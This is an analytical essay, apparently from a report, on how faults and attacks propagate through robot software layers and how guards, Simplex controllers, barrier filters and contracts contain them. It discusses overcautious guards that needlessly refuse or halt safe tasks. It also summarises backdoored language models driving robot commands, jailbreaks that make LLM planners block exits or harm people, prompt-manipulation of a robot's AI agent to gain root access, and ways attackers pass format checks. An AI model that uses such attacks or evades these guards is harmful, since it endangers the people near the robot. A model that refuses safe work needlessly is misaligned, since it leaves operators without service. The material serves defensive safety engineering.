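Ma and colleagues argue that small errors grow as they pass around the loop of perception, decision and action. Feng and colleagues name four ways this growth happens: through data flow, control flow, timing and feedback. Simple arithmetic for the hospital robot can illustrate each one.

An error grows through data flow when other programs build on a wrong value. If the robot misjudges its heading by 2 degrees, its estimate of the position of a bed 10 metres away is off by about 35 centimetres. If the robot then uploads that estimate to a shared map, the rest of the fleet plans around the wrong position.

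Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its instructions, including the choices it makes between them. A tiny change in a value can reverse such a choice. If the robot stops for a person only when the detector's confidence is above 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes it drive on at full speed.

The faster a machine moves, the farther it travels during a delay. In 0.2 seconds, the hospital robot moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 16 centimetres, while a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres.

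Feedback can make an error grow even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose the robot repeatedly measures its distance *e* from the middle of a corridor and steers back by *K* times that distance. After each correction, the remaining distance is

*e*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *K*)*e*.

If *K* is 0.5, each correction halves the distance. Suppose a wrong setting makes the robot steer too sharply, so that *K* is 2.2. The robot then overshoots to the other side and ends up 20% farther from the middle than before. After ten corrections, an offset of 5 centimetres grows to 31 centimetres.

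The same formula explains why most errors in a well-adjusted robot never matter. Feedback removes them within a few cycles, before anyone notices.

### Errors that never reach the motors

An error can also disappear when one program translates another's output. *From Prompt to Physical Action* examines backdoors in language models whose output a robot turns into ROS 2 commands. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, a backdoor could trigger physical actions when it produced output in JSON, the structured format used for commands. Backdoors that worked through ordinary sentences did not reliably produce anything the robot could execute.

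Suppose the hospital robot's language model has to fill in two fields, a room from a list of 40 and a speed of up to 0.8 metres per second. The program that reads the command rejects "leave as fast as you can" and room 93, which isn't on the list, but it accepts room 12 at 0.8 metres per second even if the nurse asked for room 21.

The command format therefore protects better against nonsense than against a wrong but permitted value. If a model garbles its output at random and the format lets through one garbled command in 50, the format removes 98% of these errors. But an attacker who knows the format can make every command pass, so the 98% figure doesn't measure the risk of an attack. The robot also needs a safe way to behave when a command is rejected and no valid one arrives.

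Xu and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to sensors in a survey of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles. Their "action-flow" model follows a false input from sensing through state estimation and planning to the vehicle's final action. At each stage, the analyst checks whether the false input changes the result. If perception discards a few false lidar points as noise, the attack ends there.

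The model also helps with the opposite case, in which perception seems to work well but the action is wrong. Suppose the hospital robot is 60 centimetres wide and must pass through an 80-centimetre gap between a wall and a bed. A false scan places the bed 25 centimetres too far from the wall. The detector still finds the bed, so a test that counts detected objects would record a success. But the planner steers for the middle of a gap that appears to be 105 centimetres wide, and the robot's side runs 2.5 centimetres into the bed. Feng and colleagues cite attacks of this kind, which leave the usual perception scores high but still make the planner fail.

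### Working back from the unsafe command

STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, goes in the opposite direction, from the harm back to the commands. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
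4. Look for reasons why the controller might give the unsafe command, or why the machine might not carry out a safe one.

In the third step, the analyst considers four possibilities. A required command may be missing, or a command may be dangerous to give at all. A command may also come too early, too late or in the wrong order. One that continues over time may end too soon or go on too long.

One hazard is that the hospital robot moves while somebody's hand is in its drawer. An analyst who uses the chains would look for ways to make the robot treat an open drawer as closed. Dried syrup could jam the drawer's switch (L1). Another program could publish a false "drawer closed" message, or a true one could arrive late (L2). An update could contain a mistake in the departure rule (L4). Each of these faults ends with the robot moving, and each suggests a check at a particular interface.

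STPA produces a different list. The robot's two main commands here are "depart" and "hold", which keeps the brakes on.

| Unsafe command | In this case | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No "hold" when someone opens the drawer at an elevator | The software checks the drawer only at loading stations |
| Given when it is dangerous | "Depart" while a second nurse is reaching in | The first nurse has tapped "done" on the screen |
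| Too early | "Depart" the moment the drawer shuts | A nurse's lanyard is caught in it |
| Ends too soon | "Hold" expires after 60 seconds | The designer assumed that loading never takes longer |

All four can happen without anything breaking or anyone attacking the robot. The chains would probably not cover them, because a chain starts at an abnormal entry point and these cases have none. The same problem would apply to the robot that stopped in the fire doorway.

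But the STPA list doesn't show how easily a stranger could forge the "drawer closed" message. STPA can list a forged message as a cause of a wrong command, but the analysts need a threat model to find out who could send it and how much work that would take. STPA also depends on the diagram from its second step. If the analysts leave the technician's service app off that diagram, they won't ask what happens when a technician tests the wheels during loading.

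Feng and colleagues place STPA in a tradition that focuses on L1 and L2. But in this example, the control structure would include the dispatcher in L4 and both nurses, and two of the four reasons concern what people do or assume. The maker of a hospital robot could first use STPA to decide which commands are dangerous, then use the chains to find the interfaces through which a fault or an attacker could produce those commands.

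### The Unitree G1: through the cloud and back

Laflamme's takeover of the Unitree G1, which he disclosed on 27 August 2026, shows how an intrusion can reach the computer that controls the motors when several boundaries fail, four in this case. He found two routes to that computer, one starting from Bluetooth range and the other from the robot's network.

| Boundary | What failed |
|---|---|
| Radio | The robot gave its encrypted key material to any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing |
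| Cloud | Unitree's service unlocked this material for any account, without checking who owned the robot |
| Application | The robot's Wi-Fi setup program and its chatbot service accepted input without proper checks |
| Privilege | Through these services, an intruder gained root access, meaning unrestricted rights over the computer |

The encryption was meant to make up for the open radio connection. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only Unitree's cloud held the private key, so a device that obtained the encrypted material by radio could not decrypt it on its own. An engineer who reviewed only the robot's radio interface might have judged the design acceptable, because the missing check was in L4.

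The route doesn't match any of the survey's three chains. It begins in L2 with the setup connection, goes up to L4 for the key and returns to L2. It also uses the chatbot, which belongs at least partly to L3, although the intruder doesn't need to influence the chatbot's decisions. Middleware compromise is the closest match, but that chain leaves out the cloud, where Unitree made its quickest repair.

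Laflamme demonstrated unrestricted access to the computer. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), this computer also controls the camera, the speaker and other key components, and Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He showed that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range, but he tested this with only two robots in one room.

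The effects on the robot's movement are inferred. Paganini quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do, which includes tampering with the movement software and disabling collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds. The inference is reasonable because the computer controls the motors, but it doesn't establish how fast or how hard a hijacked G1 could move, and any limits in the motor controllers might still apply. The physical consequence has the weakest evidence of the five descriptors.

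Unitree's cloud fix only partly closed the Bluetooth route. An intruder could still use it with an account linked to that particular robot or a key obtained earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The fix did not affect the network route, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes as open to attackers without a login. The September firmware reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

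Other work on Unitree's robots describes different crossings between layers. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports an earlier takeover through the same kind of Bluetooth setup interface, which affected two humanoids and two robot dogs. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a conference talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao, describes a path from L3 to L2 in which they manipulated the robot's AI agent with crafted instructions and gained root access through it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* records that some firmware versions of the Go2 robot dog had no authentication for DDS, a condition that the survey's middleware chain depends on.

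*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* presents its findings on the G1 as confirming theoretical predictions about vulnerabilities that spread across layers. Together, these reports make a good case that such paths exist in products on sale, but they all concern one manufacturer, so they are weak evidence of how common the paths are in other robots.

### The Cruise collision: an accident after the accident

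On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

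In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel published the report of an investigation commissioned by Cruise, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software had classified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to move the car out of traffic after such a collision, which normally lowers the risk of a second crash. According to Exponent, the woman's legs remained visible to a side camera. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

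The second part of the accident began with a wrong classification in L3. The planner chose the manoeuvre that suited this classification, and the motors carried it out. At the coupling interface, the planner treated "side impact" as a sufficient reason to move. Nobody had attacked the car, and the published account does not list a broken sensor or a lost message as a cause.

An STPA team would describe the same event as the command "pull over", given while a person is under the car. This describes a wider problem than a bad classifier. After any collision, whatever the point of impact, the car needed evidence that nobody was underneath before it moved. This requirement is easy to see in hindsight, and we can't tell from the accident whether an STPA team would have thought of it beforehand.

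The rule to pull over was also reasonable. In the Wuhan stoppage, passengers were stranded because their cars stayed in the traffic lanes, and pulling over would have helped. Ma and colleagues point out that the same action can have very different consequences in different physical states.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and changed how they respond after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. A trial fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need 500 days to cover even 10 million miles, so a staged release would probably not have revealed the problem.

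Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and the company later paid penalties over its reporting. An investigator who relied on that report would have analysed the first impact, which the car had little time to avoid, and missed the chain of events that began after the car had stopped.

### When safe steps add up to harm

Ma and colleagues warn that safety is "not compositional", meaning that a series of individually safe decisions can still be unsafe as a whole. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and one can arise in a hospital corridor.

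The corridor is 2.4 metres wide. A delivery robot pulls over to let someone pass and takes up 70 centimetres, including a small gap to the wall. This leaves 1.7 metres, enough for a bed that needs 1.1. Another robot, following the same rule, then pulls over on the opposite side. Only 1 metre is left between them, so the bed cannot get through. Each robot has kept clear of people and obstacles, and each has passed its own check that it left enough room.

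Delays can add up across layers and create a hazard even when each layer meets its own time limit. Suppose five programs handle a lidar scan one after another, and each may take up to 100 milliseconds. The robot can then take half a second to react. If its designer calculated the stopping distance with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second will stop 20 centimetres past the calculated stopping point.

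The claim is true in the sense that arbitrary limits on the parts do not guarantee the safety of the whole. But safety can sometimes be composed if the designer starts from the limit on the whole. Here, the designer can divide the 0.3 seconds equally, allowing each of the five programs 60 milliseconds. As long as every program keeps to its share and nothing else adds a delay, the total is also within its limit.

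Steps over time can also combine safely if each one preserves a condition that makes the next one safe. For example, if a robot starts out able to stop within the floor it can see, and its planner accepts only movements that leave it able to do so, then by induction it will still be able to do so after any number of movements. The robots in the corridor had no such condition for the passage as a whole. A dispatcher could have supplied one by reserving 1.1 metres of clear width before allowing another robot to pull over.

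These arguments depend on their assumptions. The 60-millisecond limits fail if an upload slows all five programs at once, and the stopping condition fails on a wet floor unless the planner uses the lower braking rate. Ma and colleagues contrast embodied AI with older machines, whose makers could often enforce safety in the control software. But neither example here needs a learned model. Learning makes the problem harder mainly because a model's behaviour is hard to describe as a limit that other programs can rely on, and because retraining can change that behaviour.

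### What a straight line misses in a loop

A robot's control software runs in a loop, unlike a propagation chain, which has a beginning and an end. The robot's movements change what its sensors measure next, and this feedback can hide an error as well as enlarge it.

Return to the robot that steers towards the middle of the corridor. Suppose a knock has shifted its lidar, so that every measurement of its sideways position is wrong by a constant amount *b*. The robot now corrects *e* + *b* instead of *e*:

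*e*<sub>next</sub> = *e* − *K*(*e* + *b*).

With *K* at 0.5, the robot settles where *e* = −*b*. If *b* is 10 centimetres, it drives 10 centimetres off centre while its measurements show it in the middle. Better steering makes the robot follow the wrong line more closely. A program that monitors the measured offset will detect nothing unusual, because the loop has reduced that offset to zero. Feng and colleagues describe such a system as operating on "a coherent but false state". A second measurement from a sensor that the knock did not affect would reveal the error.

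Other loops pass through people and take months. Suppose nurses notice that the robot is slow to get around parked beds and start moving them out of its way. The fleet's records then show clear corridors. Developers train the next model on these records, and it learns to drive faster past doorways. Then an agency nurse who doesn't know about the habit leaves a bed just beyond a doorway, and the robot hits it. The records were accurate, and it would be arbitrary to name the nurses, the training or the speed as the hazard's entry point.

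An analyst can turn a fast loop into a chain by writing out each cycle separately, from scan to command to movement to the next scan. This works well for the last second before a collision. For the nurses' loop, the chain would have to cover months of deliveries and at least one round of training. STPA represents loops directly, since its diagram includes the information that returns to each controller. But this diagram looks the same whether *K* is 0.5 or 2.2. To find out whether an error will shrink or grow, engineers have to measure the robot's response, and repeat the measurement as its parts wear.

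## What can stop a hazard at a boundary, and how well does it work?

A wrong value does harm only if the next part of the robot acts on it. Engineers can therefore place a guard at the interface, a program or circuit that determines whether the robot acts on each incoming value. Feng and colleagues would apply this to language models in particular, treating their outputs as "untrusted suggestions" and giving them no direct control of the motors.

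The approach works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The hospital robot's planner may have billions of parameters, but a program that compares the commanded speed with the distance to the nearest obstacle may need only twenty lines. An engineer can test those lines thoroughly, or even prove them correct, without knowing why the planner chose that speed. However, every command has to pass through the guard. To prevent another program from bypassing it and sending velocities straight to the wheels, the guard needs authenticated messages or a place inside the motor controller.

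*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training, which some researchers prefer to separate guardrails, improves a model's usual behaviour but puts no check between an occasional bad decision and the motors. For example, the robot arm that learned to withdraw from hazardous tasks still completed two of them because it had no separate safeguard to stop it.

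### Switching to a backup in time

The Simplex architecture, used in aircraft and robots, divides control among three parts. An advanced controller drives the robot in normal conditions and can be of any complexity. A safe controller may be slow or clumsy, but engineers have proved that it keeps the robot within a set of safe states. A decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller's commands reach the motors. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned this design into a programming framework for robots whose programs communicate through topics, as in ROS.

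The main difficulty is deciding when to switch to the safe controller. If the decision module switches only when the robot is about to hit something, even a perfect safe controller will fail. A state therefore counts as safe only if the safe controller can still succeed from there. For the hospital robot, this could mean that it can still stop before it reaches the obstacle.

At each check, SOTER's decision module calculates every state the robot could reach within 2Δ, where Δ is the time between checks, whatever commands the advanced controller gives. If any of those states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over. Looking ahead by 2Δ gives it enough time to do so, because a check that finds no danger guarantees safety for 2Δ, and Δ of that remains at the next check. If that check finds danger, the safe controller can act before the guarantee expires, because it runs at least once every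 Δ.

Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 0.8 metres per second, can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and has a top speed of 1 metre per second. Its decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the planner accelerates for 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.18 metres and reaches its top speed. It then needs 0.5 metres to brake. The module therefore has to switch to the slower controller when the obstacle is 0.68 metres away, although a robot that braked at once would need only 0.32 metres. If the module ran every half second, it would have to switch at 1.48 metres, and the robot would spend much more of its time under that controller.

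Older versions of Simplex often had no safe way to return control to the advanced controller. SOTER defines a smaller set of "safer" states, from which the robot will stay safe for 2Δ whatever the advanced controller does. Once the safe controller has brought the robot into that set, the advanced controller resumes. The programmer chooses the margin, and if it is too small, the two controllers may keep taking over from each other.

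The proof of safety requires almost no knowledge of the advanced controller, which may contain a neural network or a serious bug, as long as the controller's commands stay within the range that the analysis assumed. The proof also assumes that every part runs on schedule and that the robot's estimates of its own state are accurate within known bounds. It covers only the dangers that the engineers included in their definition of safe. Braking was the wrong backup for the robot in the fire doorway. If its makers had counted a blocked fire door as unsafe, they would have needed a safe controller that could drive the robot out of the doorway.

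Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that patrolled a small city. With the advanced controller alone, the drone flew a short course in an average of 10 seconds but sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 with SOTER. They built similar guards for the battery and the route planner. The battery guard lands the drone while it still has enough charge to come down from its maximum height, even if the advanced controller uses as much power as possible before the guard takes over.

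They then simulated 104 hours of flight. The safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. If the 109 successes do not include these crashes, the guard failed about a quarter of the times it was needed.

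Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes. This is plausible, since the delays broke the proof's assumption about timing, but the experiment did not test it. The proof about decisions in L3 still depended on the scheduling of programs in L2. The experiment also used an easy simulated city, with no wind and with stationary obstacles whose positions the drone knew in advance.

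### Slowing down near an obstacle

A guard can also adjust a command without replacing the controller. Feng and colleagues recommend filters that use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from an unsafe state. Suppose a faster version of the hospital robot, with the same brakes but a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, is at a distance *d* from a stationary obstacle and must never come closer than *d*<sub>min</sub>. The barrier function is the spare distance,

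*h* = *d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>,

and the robot is safe as long as *h* is not negative. If the robot drives towards the obstacle at speed *v*, the spare distance shrinks at the rate *v*. The filter lets it shrink quickly when there is plenty left and only slowly when there is little:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

Since d*h*/d*t* equals −*v*, this gives the speed limit

*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>).

If the robot always drives exactly at this limit, the spare distance after time *t* is its starting value multiplied by *e*<sup>−*αt*</sup>. This distance shrinks but never reaches zero, so the robot slows down smoothly and never crosses the minimum distance.

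If *α* is 2 per second, *d* is 1.0 metre and *d*<sub>min</sub> is 0.5 metres, the limit is 1.0 metre per second. If the planner commands 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces this to 1.0, and if it commands 0.7, the filter changes nothing. In general, such a filter outputs the permitted command closest to the one proposed, so it interferes with the task as little as possible.

The formula assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. To stay within the limit as it approaches at 1.0 metre per second, the robot would have to brake at *αv*, or 2 metres per second squared, twice what its brakes can manage. Lowering *α* to 1 per second halves the required braking to 1 metre per second squared, but it also halves the limit at the same distance, to 0.5 metres per second. If a person walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the limit becomes *α*(*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>) − *w*. At a distance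 of 1 metre, with *α* at 2 per second and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the limit is −0.6 metres per second, so the robot would have to back away.

**A false distance.** Suppose a faulty or deceived sensor reports 2.0 metres when the true distance is 1.0. The filter still works as its designers proved it would, but it uses the false distance, so it calculates a limit of 3.0 metres per second and lets the command of 1.5 pass. The robot covers the spare half metre and crosses the minimum distance in a third of a second. If the sensor continues to report one metre too much, it reports 1.0 metre when the robot touches the obstacle, and the filter still permits a speed of 1.0 metre per second.

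A guard that uses the planner's sensor shares the planner's errors. A second distance measurement from a sensor that works on a different principle might help, but a more careful proof or a faster filter would not. Kim and colleagues propose auxiliary sensors to check the robot's main perception.

Engineers can also allow for sensor errors in advance. Feng and colleagues point to research on perception contracts, which state how far a perception program's output may be from the truth for the rest of the system to stay safe. A contract for the hospital robot might require the measured distance to be within 0.2 metres of the true one in normal corridor lighting. The filter can then subtract 0.2 metres from every measurement, which lowers the speed limit in the example from 1.0 to 0.6 metres per second. The lower limit applies even when the sensor is perfectly accurate. An error of a full metre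 breaks the contract, so someone also has to test whether the perception program meets it, and the robot needs a way to recognize conditions that the contract does not cover.

### Checking what an instruction means

A speed filter cannot detect that a robot is taking a patient someone else's medicine. Several research groups have therefore built guards that check instructions and plans before the robot moves.

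*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guard that works in two stages. The robot's owner first writes general rules, such as "avoid hazardous areas". A language model then uses the robot's current map to turn these rules into precise constraints. If the map shows a chemical spill in corridor B, for example, the constraint might be "never go to corridor B". This model does not receive the user's instructions, so a user cannot easily get it to drop a rule.

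In the second stage, a conventional program checks each of the planner's proposed actions against the constraints. It accepts the plan if every constraint holds and otherwise replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them. The constraints are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, so Ravichandran and colleagues can prove that the second stage enforces them correctly. Any failure must come from the first stage, where the language model may write the wrong constraint. In some tests, the model had to recognize that a hammer could also be a weapon.

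The RoboGuard tests mostly used jailbreaks that asked a robot to do things like block an emergency exit or knock a shelf onto someone. The strongest jailbreak made the unguarded planner comply in 92.3% of attempts, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When the attacker could also inspect the guard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%. It also allowed all ten kinds of safe task, though ten are too few to show how often it would stop a robot needlessly.

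Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, also tested for missing information. Their guard, SafeGate, has a language model list the hazards that could come from the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. It then matches each hazard to a template that people have written. A program with fixed rules makes the decision:

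- It rejects the task if a severe hazard cannot be prevented.
- It asks a person if important information is missing or no template fits.
- It authorizes the task otherwise, and attaches a contract.

The contract lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot at once. If someone says "bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom", SafeGate should ask what is in the bottle.

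Obi and colleagues compared five guards on their own benchmark of 230 household and assistance tasks. SELP, an earlier guard, derives constraints from the wording of the command. The last two rows are ordinary language models prompted to judge the task. The final column applies each guard's rate to 200 safe instructions, which might be a busy day for a hospital's robots.

| Guard | Unsafe tasks accepted | Safe tasks accepted | Needless refusals or questions per 200 safe tasks |
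|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 14 |
| SELP | 26.0% | 85.5% | 29 |
| RoboGuard | 39.0% | 74.7% | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 51.8% | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 12.0% | 176 |

SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so most of its advantage over GPT-4o alone must come from the templates and fixed rules. But the same team wrote the first templates and the benchmark, which may have favoured SafeGate. With 100 unsafe tasks, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard let 28 through. The test included no safe tasks, so a guard that refused everything would have done as well as SafeGate.

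SafeGate did worst on ambiguous tasks, where it should have asked for clarification. It asked about only 28.3% of them and decided the rest itself, whereas GPT-4o on its own asked about 91.3%. The zero in the table excludes these tasks, so it does not show that SafeGate never authorizes something dangerous.

RoboGuard let through 2.3% of harmful plans in the test by its makers, Ravichandran and colleagues, and 39% of unsafe tasks in the test by Obi and colleagues. Both figures may be correct, because the tests covered different hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues used openly malicious requests that their three rules covered well, while Obi and colleagues included everyday dangers that arise from a missing fact or appear only after the robot has finished. A hospital would need a test with instructions like its own before it could rely on either figure.

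### Delays and needless stops

Guards that use a language model also take time. Ravichandran and colleagues report that one RoboGuard check uses a single query of about 4,300 tokens. If such a query took three seconds, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel 2.4 metres before the answer arrived. A check like this can approve a route before departure, but the robot needs a faster guard to react to a person who steps out of a doorway.

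Kim and colleagues therefore propose a decision gate, which checks the meaning and context of whole plans, and an action gate, which limits each motor command. If the decision gate is slow, the action gate can reduce the robot's speed in the meantime. The researchers argue for this design and illustrate it with examples, but report no tests of it.

More gates also mean more needless stops. If two gates each independently stop 5% of safe tasks, together they stop 9.75%. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot may become unusable if each gate applies its strictest rule without regard to the others. They suggest letting the decision gate approve a doubtful plan if the action gate can keep the necessary distance while the robot carries it out. This avoids some stops but removes one of two separate barriers, so the action gate has to be reliable.

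Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous. When SafeGate's monitor detects a violation, it halts the robot and rejects all further actions so that a faulty planner cannot restart it. This is sensible in an empty kitchen, but a robot carrying a hot pan will stand there holding it until someone intervenes.

### When two guards fail together

Designers often add a second guard in case the first one misses something. Suppose each guard misses 1% of hazardous commands. If the misses are independent, both guards miss the same command in

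0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01% of cases. Now suppose a tenth of each guard's misses have a common cause, such as a dirty lidar, which defeats both at once. These shared misses make up 0.1% of all hazardous commands. The other misses, 0.9% for each guard, still coincide by chance in 0.0081% of cases. The total is

0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

Out of a million hazardous commands, about 1,080 would get past both guards instead of 100. A third guard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause alone would still let 1,000 through. Halving the share of common misses, which safety engineers call the beta factor, would reduce the total to about 590.

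Protections in different layers may depend on the same equipment, even though a diagram with one in each of the four layers can make them look like independent barriers. These pairs from the hospital robot share equipment in this way.

| Two protections | What they share | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection and the speed filter | A lidar | A smear on its window |
| A gate for instructions and a gate for actions | A language model | A hazard the model does not recognize |
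| The decision module and the safe controller | A processor | An upload that delays both |
| The speed filter and the motor controller's limit | A software update | A wrong value for the wheel radius |

The gates in *LEASH* (2026), a design for robots that plan with a language model, illustrate the second row. One gate checks the task before each round of planning, another checks each action, and a third pauses the robot partway through an action to check a particular operation. All three use the same safety policy and the same decision model. They may still catch different errors because they run at different times with different information. For example, a danger that was out of view at the start may be visible later. But if the model has not learned that two cleaning products react with each other, three gates may be no more likely than one to catch that hazard.

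Using models from different companies only partly solves this problem. Kim and colleagues want a guard to share neither parameters nor training data with the model it checks, but they acknowledge that this is hard because different companies' models often learn from similar data. A signed update doesn't make the last pair independent either, since a faulty update can still have a valid signature. A better second guard for the hospital robot might be a bumper that cuts the motor power through its own circuit. It would act only after contact, but a dirty lidar, a frozen processor or a language model's error would not disable it.

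Designers can estimate the share of common misses by testing both guards on the same hazardous cases and counting how often both fail, but this takes a large test. In 10,000 cases, independent guards would miss about one together, and guards with a beta factor of one tenth would miss about eleven. With 100 cases, the expected numbers are 0.01 and 0.11, so designers would probably see no joint failure either way.

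### Can a hard limit prevent social harm?

A common objection to hard limits is that much of the harm a robot can do depends on its social setting, which no single limit on speed or distance can account for. Scissors help a surgeon but endanger a toddler, and a robot waiting quietly beside a bed may be welcome during a delivery but deeply intrusive while a nurse is washing the patient.

Kim and colleagues accept that physical filters cannot recognize such situations. They propose that one part of the system interpret the situation and turn its conclusion into a limit that another part can enforce. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitoring software increases the distance the robot must keep from the child from 0.3 metres, which would be enough to avoid a collision, to 1.0 metre because of the heat. The robot slows down, takes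 another route and puts the pan down farther away. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while still holding the pan.

With *α* at 2 per second and a stationary child 1.2 metres away, the barrier function lets the robot approach at up to 1.8 metres per second under the ordinary clearance, but only 0.4 under the larger one. The filter can enforce the lower limit without any representation of heat or children.

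This is a good reply for harms that a robot can prevent by changing its distance, speed, force, route or timing. For example, the robot at the bedside could wait outside the curtain. Some other harms allow a different hard check. Keeping a greater distance doesn't make it safe to deliver the wrong medicine, but the robot can keep its drawer locked until the barcode on the box matches the one on the patient's wristband. For harms such as frightening a confused patient or repeating a diagnosis in front of visitors, engineers can write rules for the obvious cases, but a model or a person has to judge the rest.

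Even with the reply, the robot still depends on the interpretation being correct. A filter can reliably enforce a clearance of 1.0 metre once it receives that number, just as RoboGuard's second stage enforces the constraints from the first. But if the monitoring software misclassifies the hot pan as cold, the filter will let the robot carry it to within 0.3 metres of the child.

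## Who is responsible for safety at each layer and boundary?

When monitoring software mistakes a hot pan for a cold one and the pan burns a child, "responsible" can mean several things. Engineering responsibility is the task of making a particular protection work, such as the program that judges whether the pan is hot. A legal duty is something the law requires of a person or company even if nobody gets hurt, such as assessing a robot's risks before selling it. Liability determines who pays compensation or faces punishment after harm. In this example, a programmer at a supplier may have made the mistake, the robot's maker may have had the duty to look for it, and the maker's insurer may pay the family.

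Responsibility can belong only to people and organizations, not to the layers that Feng and colleagues say "separate responsibilities". The companies that supply a robot's parts therefore have to agree on what each promises at the interfaces.

### Promises and assumptions

Engineers can write such an agreement as an assume-guarantee contract. For each part, the contract lists the assumptions *A* that the part relies on and the guarantee *G* that it offers in return. The part keeps its contract if

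*A* ⇒ *G*,

meaning that *G* holds whenever *A* does. If an assumption is false, the part has broken no promise, whatever it does. This could be a contract for the hospital robot's planner and motor controller, in a corridor where the robot can see one metre ahead:

| | Planner | Motor controller |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Measured distances are accurate. The controller starts to brake within 0.1 seconds of a command and slows the robot by at least 1 metre per second squared. | The robot is not turning sharply at speed. The load is under 30 kilograms. The floor is dry and level. |
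| Guarantees | It never commands a speed from which the robot cannot stop within the floor it sees, or any speed above 1 metre per second. It slows down before sharp turns. It turns a scan into a command within 0.2 seconds and sends a command every 0.05 seconds. | It brakes as the planner assumes. It rejects any speed above 1 metre per second, and stops the wheels if no command arrives for 0.2 seconds. |

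The planner slows the robot before sharp turns and the controller brakes as expected, so each meets the assumptions in the other's design. Their combined delay is 0.3 seconds, the reaction time used to calculate the earlier stopping distances. But neither can guarantee accurate distance measurements, a light load or a dry floor. Those guarantees have to come from the lidar's supplier, the nurses who load the robot and the hospital's cleaners, respectively.

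If the cleaners haven't been told that the floor must stay dry, no one has agreed to keep it dry. A wet floor halves the robot's braking, so the robot could hit someone even though both suppliers had kept their contracts.

The hospital could agree to keep the robot off wet floors. Alternatively, the maker could design for braking of only 0.5 metres per second squared. The highest safe speed *v* then satisfies

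0.3*v* + *v*² = 1,

which gives 0.86 metres per second. By giving up 14% of the robot's top speed, the maker no longer depends on a promise that the cleaners would have to keep every day.

The planner and the controller also rely on each other's guarantees. This apparently circular reasoning is sound if the robot starts in a safe state, such as standing still, and each guarantee depends only on what the other part has done so far. The two parts can then keep the robot safe from one command to the next.

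After a collision, investigators can compare the robot's records with the contract. If the wheels kept turning after commands stopped arriving, even though all the controller's assumptions held, the controller failed to meet its guarantee. If the floor was wet, they can ask who had agreed to keep it dry. If every assumption and guarantee held, the contract was inadequate, and whoever designed the whole robot is responsible.

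Learned models are hard to fit into such contracts. The developer of a detector cannot guarantee that it will never miss a person, and can only report what share of people it missed in particular tests. A firm guarantee, such as "never above 1 metre per second", has to come from a guard that checks the model's output.

### Who owes what

The table extends this idea to the whole hospital robot. Here, the integrator (the company that combines the parts) is the robot's maker, and the operator is the hospital.

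| Boundary | Duties | Evidence owed | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings to sensors (L1) | The component maker states the conditions in which the sensor works. The operator keeps the building within them. | Tests with glass, polished steel and steam | Nobody tests the hospital's own doors |
| Drivers and buses (L1–L2) | The component maker provides speed and current limits. The integrator sets them. | A test of each limit on the finished robot | Each company thinks the other has set the limit |
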